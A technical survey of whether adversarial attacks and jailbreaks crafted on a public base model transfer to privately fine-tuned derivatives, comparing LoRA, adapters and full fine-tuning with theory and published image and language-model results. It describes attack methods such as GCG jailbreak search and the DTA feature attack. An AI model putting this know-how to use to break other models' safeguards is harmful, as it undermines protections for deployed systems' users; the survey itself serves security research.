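# How the size and kind of fine-tuning affect whether attacks on a public base model transfer to its derivatives

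## Fine-tuning updates and attacks that transfer

Fine-tuning means training an existing machine-learning model further, usually on a modest amount of new data and for a particular purpose. Training a large model from scratch is too expensive for most developers, so they download and fine-tune a base model, which is one whose weights another organisation has published. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model computes. A derivative is a model that a developer fine-tunes from the base and whose changed weights the developer keeps private.

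Fine-tuning a public base model carries a security risk. Neural networks can fail badly on inputs designed to make them fail, and the most direct way to design such an input is to use the network's own weights. Outsiders don't have the weights of a private derivative, but an attacker may craft an input on the public base and try it on the derivative, hoping that the weakness survived the fine-tuning. This is a transfer attack, and the base is the surrogate, the model whose weights are used to craft the input. An attack crafted with full access to the target's own weights is a white-box attack.

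Whether the weakness survives probably depends on how the developer fine-tuned the model. A developer can retrain every weight or fewer than one in a thousand, and can train briefly or for a long time.

### What the attacker knows

*One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) sets out a strict version of the threat for language models. A distributor trains a base model to refuse harmful requests and releases it. A victim fine-tunes this base on private data and deploys the result. The attacker has the base's weights and knows that the derivative comes from them, but does not know the fine-tuning data, the procedure, or settings such as the learning rate. The attacker cannot send the derivative trial queries, but can fine-tune the base on other data to make stand-ins for it.

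The attacker has to know which base model the target was built on, but this is not a very demanding assumption. Tan and colleagues note that Replit and Phind have publicly named their base models, and cite work that identifies a model's base from its answers with over 90% accuracy. Identifying the base this way requires queries, which the strict version of the threat forbids. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes much the same situation for image classifiers, where the attacker has the image and the base model but knows nothing about the fine-tuning.

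The attacker lacks the delta, meaning the derivative's weights minus the base's, plus any modules that the developer added. If the delta were zero, a transfer attack would be a white-box attack. As the delta grows, the base in principle matches the target less closely.

### Ways of making a delta

The mildest method leaves the base's weights unchanged and trains only a new output layer, or head, so the delta consists of the head. The base serves as a feature extractor, turning an image into a long list of numbers (its features) that the head takes as input. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, did this with a base named DINOv2, training one head for classification and another for segmentation, which labels each region of an image.

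Partial fine-tuning trains some layers and freezes the rest. For example, one published variant of the language model GPT-2 differs from the original only in its last two layers. Full fine-tuning lets every weight change, so the delta contains as many numbers as the base model. For GPT-3, the running example in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), that means storing 175 billion numbers for each new task.

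To reduce that burden, researchers turned to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which freezes the base and trains a small number of added parameters. One family of methods inserts small new layers, called adapter modules, into the frozen network. An early design puts two in each block of a transformer, the stacked architecture that most current language models and many image models use. AdaptFormer, a later method for image models, attaches its modules alongside the existing layers.

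LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds no layers. It takes a weight matrix W of the base, freezes it, and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

W' = W + BA

Suppose W has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, a common size in language models with about seven billion weights. At rank 8, B is 4096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4096, so training adjusts 2 × 4096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the 16.8 million in W. The share of the whole model is smaller, because developers usually adapt only some of the matrices. Tan and colleagues used rank 8 on two matrices in each attention layer of Llama-2-7B, a public language model from Meta, and the trained parameters came to about 0.06% of the total.

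That percentage does not show how many of the model's weights change, or by how much. The product BA is a full 4096 by 4096 matrix, and adding it to W can alter all 16.8 million entries. LoRA restricts the pattern of the change, because every row of BA is a weighted sum of the same eight rows, but it does not limit the size of the change. Hu and colleagues start B at zero, so the derivative begins as an exact copy of the base. They also multiply the correction by a constant whose effect, they say, is roughly that of the learning rate. Two adapters of the same rank can therefore end up at quite different distances from the base. Researchers usually measure this with weight distance, a norm of the delta (a single number for its overall magnitude), usually divided by the norm of the base's weights. A full fine-tune with a tiny learning rate could have a small weight distance even if it changes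 every weight.

There is also no sharp line between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues note that LoRA roughly recovers the flexibility of full fine-tuning if one applies it to all the weight matrices, trains the bias terms too and keeps raising the rank.

Preference training, often called RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), is defined by what the training rewards rather than by which weights change, so a developer can update every weight or train only a LoRA adapter. Typically, a separate reward model trained on people's choices between answers scores the outputs, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Tan and colleagues applied it to models they had already fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, with a penalty on drift in the model's behaviour. Such a penalty limits changes to the outputs directly, but changes to the weights only indirectly.

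### How attackers make the inputs

For images, the attacker looks for a change too small to alter what a person sees. Zheng and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The attacker computes gradients to estimate how a slight change to each pixel would affect some objective, adjusts the pixels slightly in the direction that improves it, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. A few dozen rounds or fewer are generally enough.

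Text is harder to perturb because it consists of discrete units called tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts. Automated searches for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, therefore work by substitution. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses gradients to help choose tokens for a string attached to the request, favouring those that make a compliant answer more probable. Other methods mutate and select candidate prompts without gradients.

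The attack's objective matters when the target is a derivative. A task-specific attack tries to change the final output, such as the predicted class. To craft one, the attacker needs a head for that task, but can't access the head of a private derivative. A task-agnostic attack needs no head because it tries only to push the base's features away from their original values.

Pulfer and colleagues compared attacks on a task head with attacks on the base model's features, using a small DINOv2 model with a frozen base. Without an attack, classification accuracy was 96.3% and the segmentation score was 81.4. An attack aimed at the segmentation head cut segmentation to 9.2 but left classification at 40.6%. The best of their feature attacks, which used neither head, cut classification to 0.1% and segmentation to 11.6. So against a frozen base, the attacker loses very little by not knowing the task,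 because every head reads the same corrupted features. Once fine-tuning changes the layers that produce those features, this reasoning no longer guarantees that an attack will transfer, so transfer has to be tested.

The missing-head problem is rare in language models. A fine-tuned chat model normally keeps the base model's vocabulary and output layer, so a jailbreak search on the base can target outputs that the derivative also has.

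### What the success rates count

Image studies disagree about whether full fine-tuning protects a derivative, and they are hard to compare partly because of how they calculate their scores.

Pulfer and colleagues report accuracy under attack. Zheng and colleagues report attack success rate (ASR), which they define as the share of all test images that the derivative misclassifies. ASR by this definition is 100% minus accuracy under attack, so 10% accuracy is 90% ASR. Both measures include clean errors, the images that the derivative would have misclassified anyway. A derivative with 85% accuracy on untouched images therefore has an ASR of 15% with no attack. Another convention counts only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, and the resulting figures are not directly comparable with the others.

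The number of classes also affects the attack success rate (ASR). A classifier whose features carry no information will still be right about one time in ten if there are ten classes. On LoRA derivatives of one base, Zheng and colleagues measured an ASR of 90.5% on CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and 99.1% on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). The attack probably wiped out the useful information in both cases, with the difference due to chance guesses.

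A program called a judge usually decides whether a model's answer to a jailbreak counts as a failure, and judges can differ widely. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases gave the attack an ASR of 96.0%, while a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were gave it 2.7%. When the researchers read a sample of 50 final responses, they found that 31 had translated the request back into English without answering it. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that a judge's false positives directly raise the measured ASR.

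The number of attempts also affects the ASR. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and 90 attempts, that chance is about 60%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue from cases like these that two ASRs are comparable only if they estimate the same underlying quantity and each estimates it validly. ASRs from different papers often fail to meet that condition. It is much easier to meet within one paper that uses one judge and a fixed number of attempts, but fine-tuning changes how a model writes, so the judge may still misclassify one derivative's outputs more often than another's.

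Tan and colleagues use a stricter measure, the transfer success rate (TSR):

TSR = prompts that succeed on both the base and the derivative ÷ all prompts crafted

A prompt counts toward TSR only if it also succeeds on the base model, so TSR cannot exceed the success rate on the base. On one set of harmful requests, GCG succeeded on 24% of attempts against Llama-2-13B and 72% against Baichuan2-7B, and the average TSRs on their derivatives were 9.4% and 39.6%. By raw TSR, the Baichuan2 family looks four times as exposed to transfer. Dividing each TSR by the success rate on its base gives roughly 39% and 55%, a much smaller gap. Raw TSR describes the danger from a particular attack, while the ratio is closer to measuring what share of working attacks survive fine-tuning.

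### Four controls

A transfer rate on its own is therefore hard to interpret. A sound comparison of fine-tuning methods needs four other numbers beside it.

The first is the failure rate without an attack. For images this is the clean error, and for language models it is the share of unaltered requests that the judge marks as successes. Nguyen and colleagues found a share of 30% on Vicuna-7B, a chat model, under the refusal-phrase judge and 24% under the stricter one. If fine-tuning had weakened a derivative's refusals, a transferred prompt would appear to work even though the unaltered request would have succeeded without it. The control should also get as many attempts as the attack. Llama-2-7B refused every unaltered request in the main test, but when the researchers sampled 100 answers per request, half of the requests had at least one answer that the stricter judge marked as a success.

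Success on the base is the second control. If it is low, poor transfer may only mean that the attack was poor.

The third is the success of a white-box attack on the derivative itself, which distinguishes two explanations for a failed transfer. The derivative may have become harder to attack by any means, or it may be just as vulnerable, but to different prompts. Tan and colleagues report that GCG succeeded on 45% of requests against the base Llama-2-7B and averaged 47.4% when run directly on its derivatives, so fine-tuning had not made them harder to attack. Prompts carried over from the base had a TSR of 24.4%, so about half of the prompts that worked on the base failed on the derivatives.

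The remaining control is to measure transfer from an unrelated model, because some attacks work on almost any model and their success against a derivative is then weak evidence about its base. Tan and colleagues found that GCG prompts transferred significantly better from a derivative's own base than from other bases, which is good evidence of an inherited weakness. The difference was less clear with the strongest attack in their paper. Many pairings of a derivative with the wrong base still gave a TSR above 60%, and one did better than a correct pairing. Only the extra success from using the derivative's own base instead of an unrelated model can be attributed to the shared weights, and only that extra success can shrink because a developer chose full fine-tuning over an adapter.

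## What theory predicts about the size and direction of an update

A linear scorer is about the simplest model in which fine-tuning can weaken a transferred attack. It multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the results to get a score, w·x. A positive score puts the input in one class and a negative score puts it in the other. An attacker who can change each input number by at most ε lowers the score the most by subtracting ε where the weight is positive and adding ε where it is negative. This perturbation, −ε sign(w), lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

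Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this calculation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to explain why tiny changes can lower the score so much. The fall in the score grows with the number of inputs, even if none changes by more than ε. They tested this on logistic regression, a linear scorer whose output is converted to a probability. The attack raised a model's error rate at telling handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

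Now let a developer fine-tune the scorer, so that its weights become w + Δ. The attacker still has only w. The base's perturbation lowers the derivative's score by

ε(‖w‖₁ + sign(w)·Δ)

The first term is the effect on the base. The second adds up the contributions of the entries of Δ, each of which strengthens the attack if it has the same sign as the weight it changes and weakens it if it has the opposite sign. The update therefore reduces the effect by at most ε‖Δ‖₁, which happens only if every entry of Δ has the opposite sign to its weight. At least 1 − ‖Δ‖₁/‖w‖₁ of the effect remains. If ‖Δ‖₁ is 2% of ‖w‖₁, at least 98% of the effect carries over, whatever the update's purpose.

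So a small update guarantees transfer in this model. A large one doesn't guarantee failure, because the result then depends on direction. Take w = (2, −1, 0.5, 1) and ε = 0.1, and compare two updates:

A = (0.75, 0.75, −0.75, 0.75)

B = (−0.75, 0.75, −0.75, −0.75)

| Model | Weights | Fall in score from the base's attack | Fall from the best attack on that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (2, −1, 0.5, 1) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
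| Base + A | (2.75, −0.25, −0.25, 1.75) | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Base + B | (1.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.25) | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The two updates are the same size by any of the usual norms, and both are large, with a length 60% that of w. Under A, the gains and losses cancel, so the attack keeps its full effect. Under B, every entry has the opposite sign to its weight, and the attack loses two-thirds of its effect, the most that an update of this size can remove.

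B weakens the transferred attack so much mainly because it makes the derivative harder to attack by any means. As the last column shows, the best possible attack on that derivative achieves only 0.20, and the transferred attack falls just 0.05 short of that. The shortfall under A is also 0.05, and in both cases it comes entirely from the third weight, the only one whose sign the update reversed. Small weights are the easiest to reverse, and they contribute least to the attack.

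If the entries of Δ had random signs, they would mostly cancel. With 10,000 entries of equal size, their sum would typically be about 100 times the size of one entry, compared with 10,000 times in the worst case, so the attack would typically lose or gain about 1% of the maximum. Training on real data isn't random, but it takes a particular kind of training to produce something like B. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that for logistic regression, training on attacked inputs amounts to adding a penalty on ‖w‖₁. A step that reduces ‖w‖₁ as fast as possible moves every weight against its sign by the same amount, as B does. A developer who fine-tunes for an ordinary task has no such penalty in the objective.

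### Attacks with margin to spare

A fall in the score matters only if it changes the class. Consider the input x = (0.3, 0, 0, −0.3), which the base and both derivatives score at 0.30. With ε = 0.1, the base's attack takes the score to −0.15 on the base and on derivative A, and to +0.15 on derivative B, where it fails. An attacker with ε = 0.25 would push derivative B down to −0.075 and succeed, using the same direction. (For most inputs, fine-tuning also shifts the unattacked score by Δ·x, which can eat into the attacker's margin or add to it.)

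This is why an attack that barely works on the base is a poor test of transfer. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) distinguishes attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate from attacks that use the whole permitted change to make the surrogate as confidently wrong as possible, and reports that the second kind transfers better. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives an example of the distances involved. A perturbation needed a norm of about 1.64 to cross the source network's decision boundary. The target's boundary lay 0.32 further on average, or 0.63 further if the target had trained on attacked inputs. The attacks had a norm of 5, so they went well past both boundaries.

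### Deep networks and gradient alignment

A deep network is not linear in its input, but close to any one input it behaves almost as if it were. Let ℓ be the loss, a number that is larger the more wrong the output is, and let g be its gradient with respect to the input. For a small perturbation δ,

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ·g

The gradient now takes the place of w in the linear scorer, except that the attacker raises the loss instead of lowering a score. If fine-tuning changes the gradient at x from g to g + γ, the earlier results carry over with γ in place of Δ. The weights matter to the attack only through γ. For a small delta Δ, γ is roughly MΔ, where the entries of the matrix M measure how strongly each weight influences each entry of the gradient. A large model has far more weights than input numbers, so the weights can move in many directions without changing the gradient at a given input.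 Two deltas with the same weight distance can therefore have very different effects on an attack.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* uses the first-order expansion to compare a transfer attack with a white-box attack. Suppose the attacker may use any perturbation of length ε. The best direction on the base is along the base's gradient, and the loss it adds on the derivative is

ε × (length of the derivative's gradient) × cos θ

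where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attack adds the same amount without the cosine. So cos θ, the gradient alignment, is the share of the white-box effect that a transfer attack achieves, at least to first order. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, as in the linear example, the ratio takes a slightly different form.

Alignment falls slowly at first. If γ is at most r times as long as the base's gradient, with r below 1, the cosine is at least √(1 − r²). A 10% change in the gradient therefore leaves a cosine of at least 0.995, and a 60% change leaves at least 0.8. Once r reaches 1, alignment is no longer guaranteed.

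Alignment also doesn't reflect the size of the target's gradient. In the linear example, alignment is similar for derivatives A and B (0.90 and 0.87), but a perturbation of given length along the base's gradient has about 2.6 times as much effect on A because A's gradient is much longer. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* therefore treats alignment as a relative measure, to be read together with the size of the target's gradient. In its experiments on telling 8s from 9s, alignment correlated significantly with the ratio of the error under transfer to the error under white-box attack. The surrogates and targets were separately trained models, from logistic regression to small neural networks, so the experiments support the formula but don't measure how much fine-tuning changes alignment.

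### Where the approximation breaks down

Real perturbations are often too big for the expansion to be accurate. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of input space and change slope at the borders. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its attacked version did not share a region, and that the path towards the attacked image was significantly less linear than a path in a random direction. But crossing a border can change the gradient a lot or hardly at all, so these results do not show how much alignment is lost. Goodfellow and colleagues found that misclassifications were stable over a wide range of ε, and argued that a perturbation needs only to be large enough and have a positive dot product with the target's gradient.

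Most attacks also take many steps, and the gradients at the starting image describe only the first. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) tracked the cosine between surrogate and victim gradients through an iterative attack on tens of model pairs, and found that the gradients could grow less and less alike after some initial steps. High alignment at the clean image may therefore overstate how well the finished attack transfers. The first-order theory can also underestimate transfer. It predicts that a transfer attack can never beat a white-box one, but *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* notes cases in which it does, apparently because a smoother surrogate helps the search avoid poor local solutions.

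The approximation γ ≈ MΔ fails when the delta is large, and it fails at smaller deltas in deeper networks. The gradient of a deep network is a product of one matrix per layer, and fine-tuning changes the matrix of each layer it updates, as *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes for a public image-segmentation model. If fine-tuning increased each of 32 layers' contributions by 2%, the gradient would be 1.88 times as large. If the 2% changes had random signs, the gradient would typically change by about 11%. The same weight distance can therefore change the gradient by very different amounts, depending on whether the layers' changes reinforce each other.

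Text is a worse fit still, because tokens allow no small ε. But the prompt stays fixed once the attacker has found it, and the derivative's loss on that prompt is still a smooth function of the weights. One can therefore expand in the weights instead of the input:

ℓ_derivative(x′) ≈ ℓ_base(x′) + Δ·h

Here x′ is the finished prompt and h is the gradient of the base's loss with respect to its weights. This approximation requires a small delta but not a small change to the input. The direction of the update matters in the same way as before. An update perpendicular to h leaves the loss roughly unchanged, while training on refusals to similar prompts probably moves the weights along h. Even when the loss changes smoothly, the attack can abruptly start or stop working, because a chat model writes one token at a time and a slight change in probability near the start can turn a compliant answer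 into a refusal.

Discreteness may even help transfer, because a string of tokens represents the same text in any model with the same vocabulary. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, compared text jailbreaks with soft prompts, which are vectors that an attacker feeds directly into the network in place of tokens. Soft prompts optimised on one language model were overwhelmingly ineffective on others with the same internal width. The paper explains this by considering two networks that compute the same function with different weights because they represent it internally in different coordinates. Any attack on the input transfers perfectly between them, but an attack on the internal features transfers only in proportion to a cosine, whose average magnitude is about 1.2% for a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions. A fresh derivative starts with the base's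 coordinates, so it is a much easier target than an unrelated model for attacks on internal features too. Gupta and colleagues found that such attacks can transfer when the representations line up closely.

### Rank is not size

LoRA restricts an update's rank, the number of independent rows in the matrix, but not its size. Size is usually measured by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A 1000 by 1000 matrix with 0.01 along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the highest possible rank, 1000, but a norm of only 0.32, while a matrix of rank one can have a norm of 10. Updates A and B both have rank one, since each is a single row, but their effects on the attack are very different.

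A rank-one update can even erase a layer's response to an attack. If the attack shifts the input of a layer with weight matrix W by a unit vector u, the layer's output shifts by Wu. Adding the rank-one matrix −(Wu)uᵀ to W removes this output shift. In practice, *Snare* (2026) reports that jailbreak strings found on the base model fail on LoRA adapters trained as a defence.

A better argument for expecting adapters to preserve attacks is probabilistic. The LoRA correction BA adds nothing to a layer's output when the input is perpendicular to the rows of A. With rank 8 and 4,096 columns, a random direction has about 0.2% of its squared length in the span of those rows. If the attack's direction is unrelated to what the adapter learned, most of it should pass through unaffected. But training adjusts the rows to detect features that matter for the new data, and the attack may depend on some of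 the same features.

Comparing updates of equal norm weakens the argument further. The average squared effect on a random direction is then the same at every rank, but a low-rank update concentrates it in fewer directions. For example, with a norm of 10, a diagonal update with equal entries stretches every direction by 0.32, while a rank-one update stretches one direction by 10 and has no effect on directions perpendicular to it. So a low-rank update does more damage for its size in the worst case. If adapters do leave derivatives more exposed than full fine-tuning does, it must be because their updates tend to be smaller or to point in harmless directions, neither of which is guaranteed by low rank alone.

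### Published bounds and their assumptions

The closest published result to the linear bound comes from federated learning, in which many users train copies of a shared model on their own data. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, consider a user who crafts an attack on one copy and uses it on another. They bound the difference between the two copies' losses on the attacked input x′:

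|ℓ₁(x′) − ℓ₂(x′)| ≤ K × (distance between the weights)

This means that the wider the margin by which an attack fools the base, the farther a derivative can be from the base and still be certain to be fooled. In a classifier with C classes, a loss above ln C means that the true class has a probability below 1/C, so it cannot be the top prediction. An image that gives a ten-class base a loss of 5 exceeds that threshold by about 2.7, so it must also fool every derivative that has the same classes and is within a distance of about 2.7/K of the base.

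The weak point in K. Xiong and colleagues' argument is the assumption that one constant covers all the weights under consideration, which is hard to satisfy in a deep network. Even if a model only multiplies its input by two weights in turn, its sensitivity to one weight grows with the other, so no constant works unless both stay within limits. A constant that holds over a limited region has to allow for the most sensitive direction in it, which may make the permitted distance far too small to be useful. The bound also can't be used to predict failure on a distant derivative, only to guarantee transfer to a nearby one.

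In an early experiment across five training methods and five datasets, *Renofeation* (2020) found that, as expected, attack success fell as the distance between the derivative's weights and the base's grew. The methods also differed in other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that distance caused the drop.

*TRS* (2021) uses gradients instead of weights. It gives a lower bound on the probability that a targeted attack transfers, C − k√(1 − S), where S is the lowest gradient alignment over all possible inputs and C and k are constants that depend on the individual models. A single unusual input can lower S. A more serious problem is that the bound guarantees nothing when the derivative is an exact copy of the base. Every attack that works on the base then transfers and S is 1, but C is zero or below because its formula subtracts a ratio whose numerator is a maximum over inputs and whose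 denominator is the minimum of nearly the same quantity. The bound still captures the tendency for transfer to rise with alignment.

*TRS* also gives an upper bound on transfer, in which alignment plays a modest role. The bound includes a factor that is 2 when the gradients are identical and 1.71 when they are perpendicular. It also depends on the size of the gradients and the smoothness of the models, meaning how slowly each gradient changes from one input to a nearby one. Without smoothness, two models can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere and still have decision boundaries that nearly coincide. An experiment with groups of digit classifiers supports this. Under a 50-step white-box attack, accuracy was 0% for a group trained only to have perpendicular gradients and 93% for a group also trained for smoothness.

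Later work loosened some of these conditions. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) replaces the worst-case alignment in the lower bound with an average over the data, which researchers can estimate from a sample. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) gives each model its own smoothness and gradient size in the upper bound, which suits a derivative better because fine-tuning can change both. Other results assume the models are close. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) bounds the attack's loss on the target by its loss on the source plus the largest gap between the two near the attacked input. *Model Mimic Attack* (2024) proves that a stand-in trained to imitate the target will eventually yield a transferable attack if the stand-in learns well enough and the gradient of the difference between the models stays bounded. An attacker who can't query the derivative can't check either condition.

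*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) shows, without analyzing weights or gradients, that if two accurate classifiers rarely disagree on natural inputs, perturbations that fool both exist for most of those inputs. If they disagree on a share d of inputs, the guarantee weakens by only 2d. But the theorem assumes a particular mathematical model of how the data arise, and it proves that shared perturbations exist, not that a search on the base model will find them. It also compares predictions on the same classes, so it does not apply when the developer has given the derivative a new task.

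*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (2022) considers a derivative with a frozen base and a new linear head. It bounds the average damage from an attack by how far the attack moves the base's features, scaled by the size of the head's weights. Anyone with the public base can measure that movement. If an attack barely moves the features, the derivative is safe from it, but a large movement does not guarantee that the new head will make a mistake, because the result is only an upper bound.

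## Image models fine-tuned with adapters and in full

Two studies of image classifiers tested both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions about full fine-tuning. Pulfer and colleagues found that attacks crafted on the base model did fairly little harm to fully fine-tuned derivatives, which still classified 76% to 92% of the attacked images correctly. Zheng and colleagues achieved an average attack success rate of 93% against fully fine-tuned derivatives. LoRA gave derivatives almost no protection in either study.

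Both studies used vision transformers (ViTs). A ViT cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and passes the tokens through a stack of blocks (12 in the common "base" size). An extra token, the class token, collects information about the whole image. The last block's output tokens go to a classification head.

### Attacks that full fine-tuning mostly stopped

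Pulfer and colleagues started from the public models DINOv2, MAE (masked autoencoder) and MSN (masked siamese networks). MAE was trained to reconstruct hidden patches of an image, and MSN was trained to give a partly hidden image the same features as another view of it. They fine-tuned each model to classify ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They did this once in full and once with LoRA, at rank 8 on the query and value matrices (two of the weight matrices in each attention layer). They also trained a linear head on each frozen base and crafted every attack on this frozen version. The test images came from ImageNette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes.

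Their feature attack takes 50 small steps, each meant to turn the base model's output features further from their original direction. The task-specific attack targets the linear head's prediction. The table gives the remaining accuracy in percent.

| Base | Attack | Frozen base | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Feature | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| DINOv2 | Task-specific | 4.4 | 5.0 | 92.0 |
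| MAE | Feature | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MAE | Task-specific | 5.9 | 6.1 | 77.1 |
| MSN | Feature | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |
| MSN | Task-specific | 5.1 | 6.0 | 75.7 |

LoRA restored 4 to 10 points of accuracy under the feature attack and less than one point under the task-specific attack. Full fine-tuning restored at least 70 points in every row.

Pulfer and colleagues don't report how accurate the fine-tuned models were without an attack, so the exact loss of accuracy can't be calculated. They do report clean accuracy for the frozen versions, which was 90.5% for DINOv2, 71.5% for MAE and 85.8% for MSN. The fully fine-tuned DINOv2 was more accurate under attack than the frozen one was without an attack, so the attack probably did little damage. But if the feature attack didn't raise the fully fine-tuned MAE's accuracy, its clean accuracy was at least 87.3%, and the task-specific attack lowered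 it by at least 10 points. For MSN, the same reasoning gives a loss of at least 8.8 points.

The task-specific attack also had an advantage that it would often lack in practice, because the surrogate's head and the derivative both classified ImageNet.

Pulfer and colleagues report no white-box attack on the fully fine-tuned models, so it's unclear whether those models became harder to attack or just vulnerable to different perturbations.

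### An attack that got through

Zheng and colleagues covered many more derivatives, 90 in all. They fine-tuned three base-size ViTs on each of ten datasets, using full fine-tuning, LoRA and AdaptFormer. The ViTs were MAE, DINO and AugReg, which had learned from ImageNet by different methods. DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2, learned by matching the outputs of a second network on other views of the same image, and AugReg learned from labels. The datasets ranged from small photographs of everyday objects to car models, bird species, textures and house numbers.

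Their method, the Downstream Transfer Attack (DTA), also works on features, but it differs from the feature attack above in its objective and in the layers it attacks. The objective compares the clean and attacked images token by token. For each token at a chosen layer, DTA computes the cosine between the clean version and the attacked version, then averages over all the tokens:

similarity at layer k = average over tokens t of cos(clean token t, attacked token t)

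The attack changes the pixels to make this average as low as possible. Zheng and colleagues average over tokens because a layer's full output has 151,296 entries (197 tokens of 768 numbers each), and they argue that cosines between vectors of that length tend towards the same value for different images. Averaging also makes every patch count equally, so the attack can't reach a low score just by distorting a few tokens with large values.

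DTA chooses its layers as follows:

1. It attacks the first block, using three large steps. If the similarity there drops below 0.25, it stops and uses the result.
2. Otherwise it starts again and attacks blocks 4 to 12 together, then ranks them by how low their similarities went.
3. It picks the four blocks with the lowest similarities and attacks those four from a new starting point.

All of this happens on the base, and it works because the similarity an attack reaches there is a good guide to whether it will transfer. When Zheng and colleagues attacked different layers of each base and tried the results on derivatives fully fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the ASR rose as the similarity fell. An attacker can therefore compare candidate perturbations without querying the derivative. The best layers to attack depended heavily on how the base was pretrained. They were the first few blocks for MAE,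 blocks 7 to 9 for DINO, and the last two blocks for AugReg.

DTA's average ASR was 93.1% on full fine-tuning, 95.2% on LoRA and 95.3% on AdaptFormer. This gap of about two points is weak support for Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that parameter-efficient methods make derivatives more vulnerable. Nearly all of the gap comes from two of the thirty combinations of base and dataset, DINO on SVHN and DINO on CIFAR-10. Averaged over the other 28, the ASR is 95.8% for full fine-tuning and 96.0% for LoRA. With AugReg as the base, the ASR was slightly higher for full fine-tuning (96.4%) than for LoRA (95.8%).

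These averages also can't go much higher. A classifier that guessed at random on all ten datasets would have an average ASR of about 96%, so DTA apparently destroyed nearly all the useful information in most of the derivatives, regardless of fine-tuning method. Once that happens, we can't tell from the ASR which derivative was easier to break.

### Weaker attacks show a larger gap

Zheng and colleagues ran two older attacks on the same derivatives, and these left more room for differences.

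*Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (Ban and Dong, 2022) introduces PAP, an attack on derivatives of a public base model. The attacker adds the same perturbation to every image. To make it, the attacker searches for the perturbation that most increases the base's first-layer activations, averaged over its training images. The attacker doesn't need to know the derivative's task or the image under attack.

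*Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the other attack, the neural representation distortion method (NRDM). NRDM makes a separate perturbation for each image by maximising the distance between the features of the clean and attacked images at one internal layer. Naseer and colleagues designed it to transfer between networks and tasks. Zheng and colleagues applied it to the eighth block of each ViT.

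The average ASRs, in percent, were:

| Attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTA | 93.1 | 95.2 | 95.3 |
| NRDM | 82.5 | 85.8 | 92.5 |
| PAP | 50.7 | 63.2 | 66.5 |

Full fine-tuning is the safest under all three attacks, but its advantage over AdaptFormer grows from 2 points under DTA to 10 under NRDM and 16 under PAP. This pattern would be expected if the weaker attacks succeed only by a small margin, since full fine-tuning usually changes the features more than an adapter does. Zheng and colleagues checked this difference by comparing the eighth-block tokens of each base with those of its derivatives, and found that derivatives trained with adapters stayed closer to the base.

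The averages don't show how much the gap varies between derivatives. The next table gives ASRs, in percent, for three combinations of base and dataset.

| Base and dataset | Attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, SVHN | DTA | 37.1 | 78.0 | 90.3 |
| DINO, SVHN | NRDM | 13.7 | 62.6 | 85.2 |
| DINO, SVHN | PAP | 5.4 | 87.4 | 85.3 |
| MAE, CIFAR-10 | DTA | 89.9 | 90.5 | 90.0 |
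| MAE, CIFAR-10 | NRDM | 33.1 | 54.3 | 77.4 |
| MAE, CIFAR-10 | PAP | 90.0 | 90.2 | 90.0 |
| AugReg, SVHN | DTA | 89.9 | 81.6 | 76.9 |
| AugReg, SVHN | NRDM | 80.2 | 77.3 | 66.8 |
| AugReg, SVHN | PAP | 30.7 | 85.2 | 62.9 |

DINO on SVHN is the best case for full fine-tuning in the study. The fully fine-tuned derivative misclassified 2.7% of untouched images, and PAP added less than 3 points to that error, while the same pattern almost completely broke the LoRA and AdaptFormer derivatives. Even under DTA, the fully fine-tuned derivative classified 63% of images correctly. The difference between LoRA and AdaptFormer under DTA probably matters less than it seems. About a fifth of SVHN's test images show the digit 1, so a broken classifier that always answered "1" would have an ASR of about 80%, close to LoRA's 78.0%.

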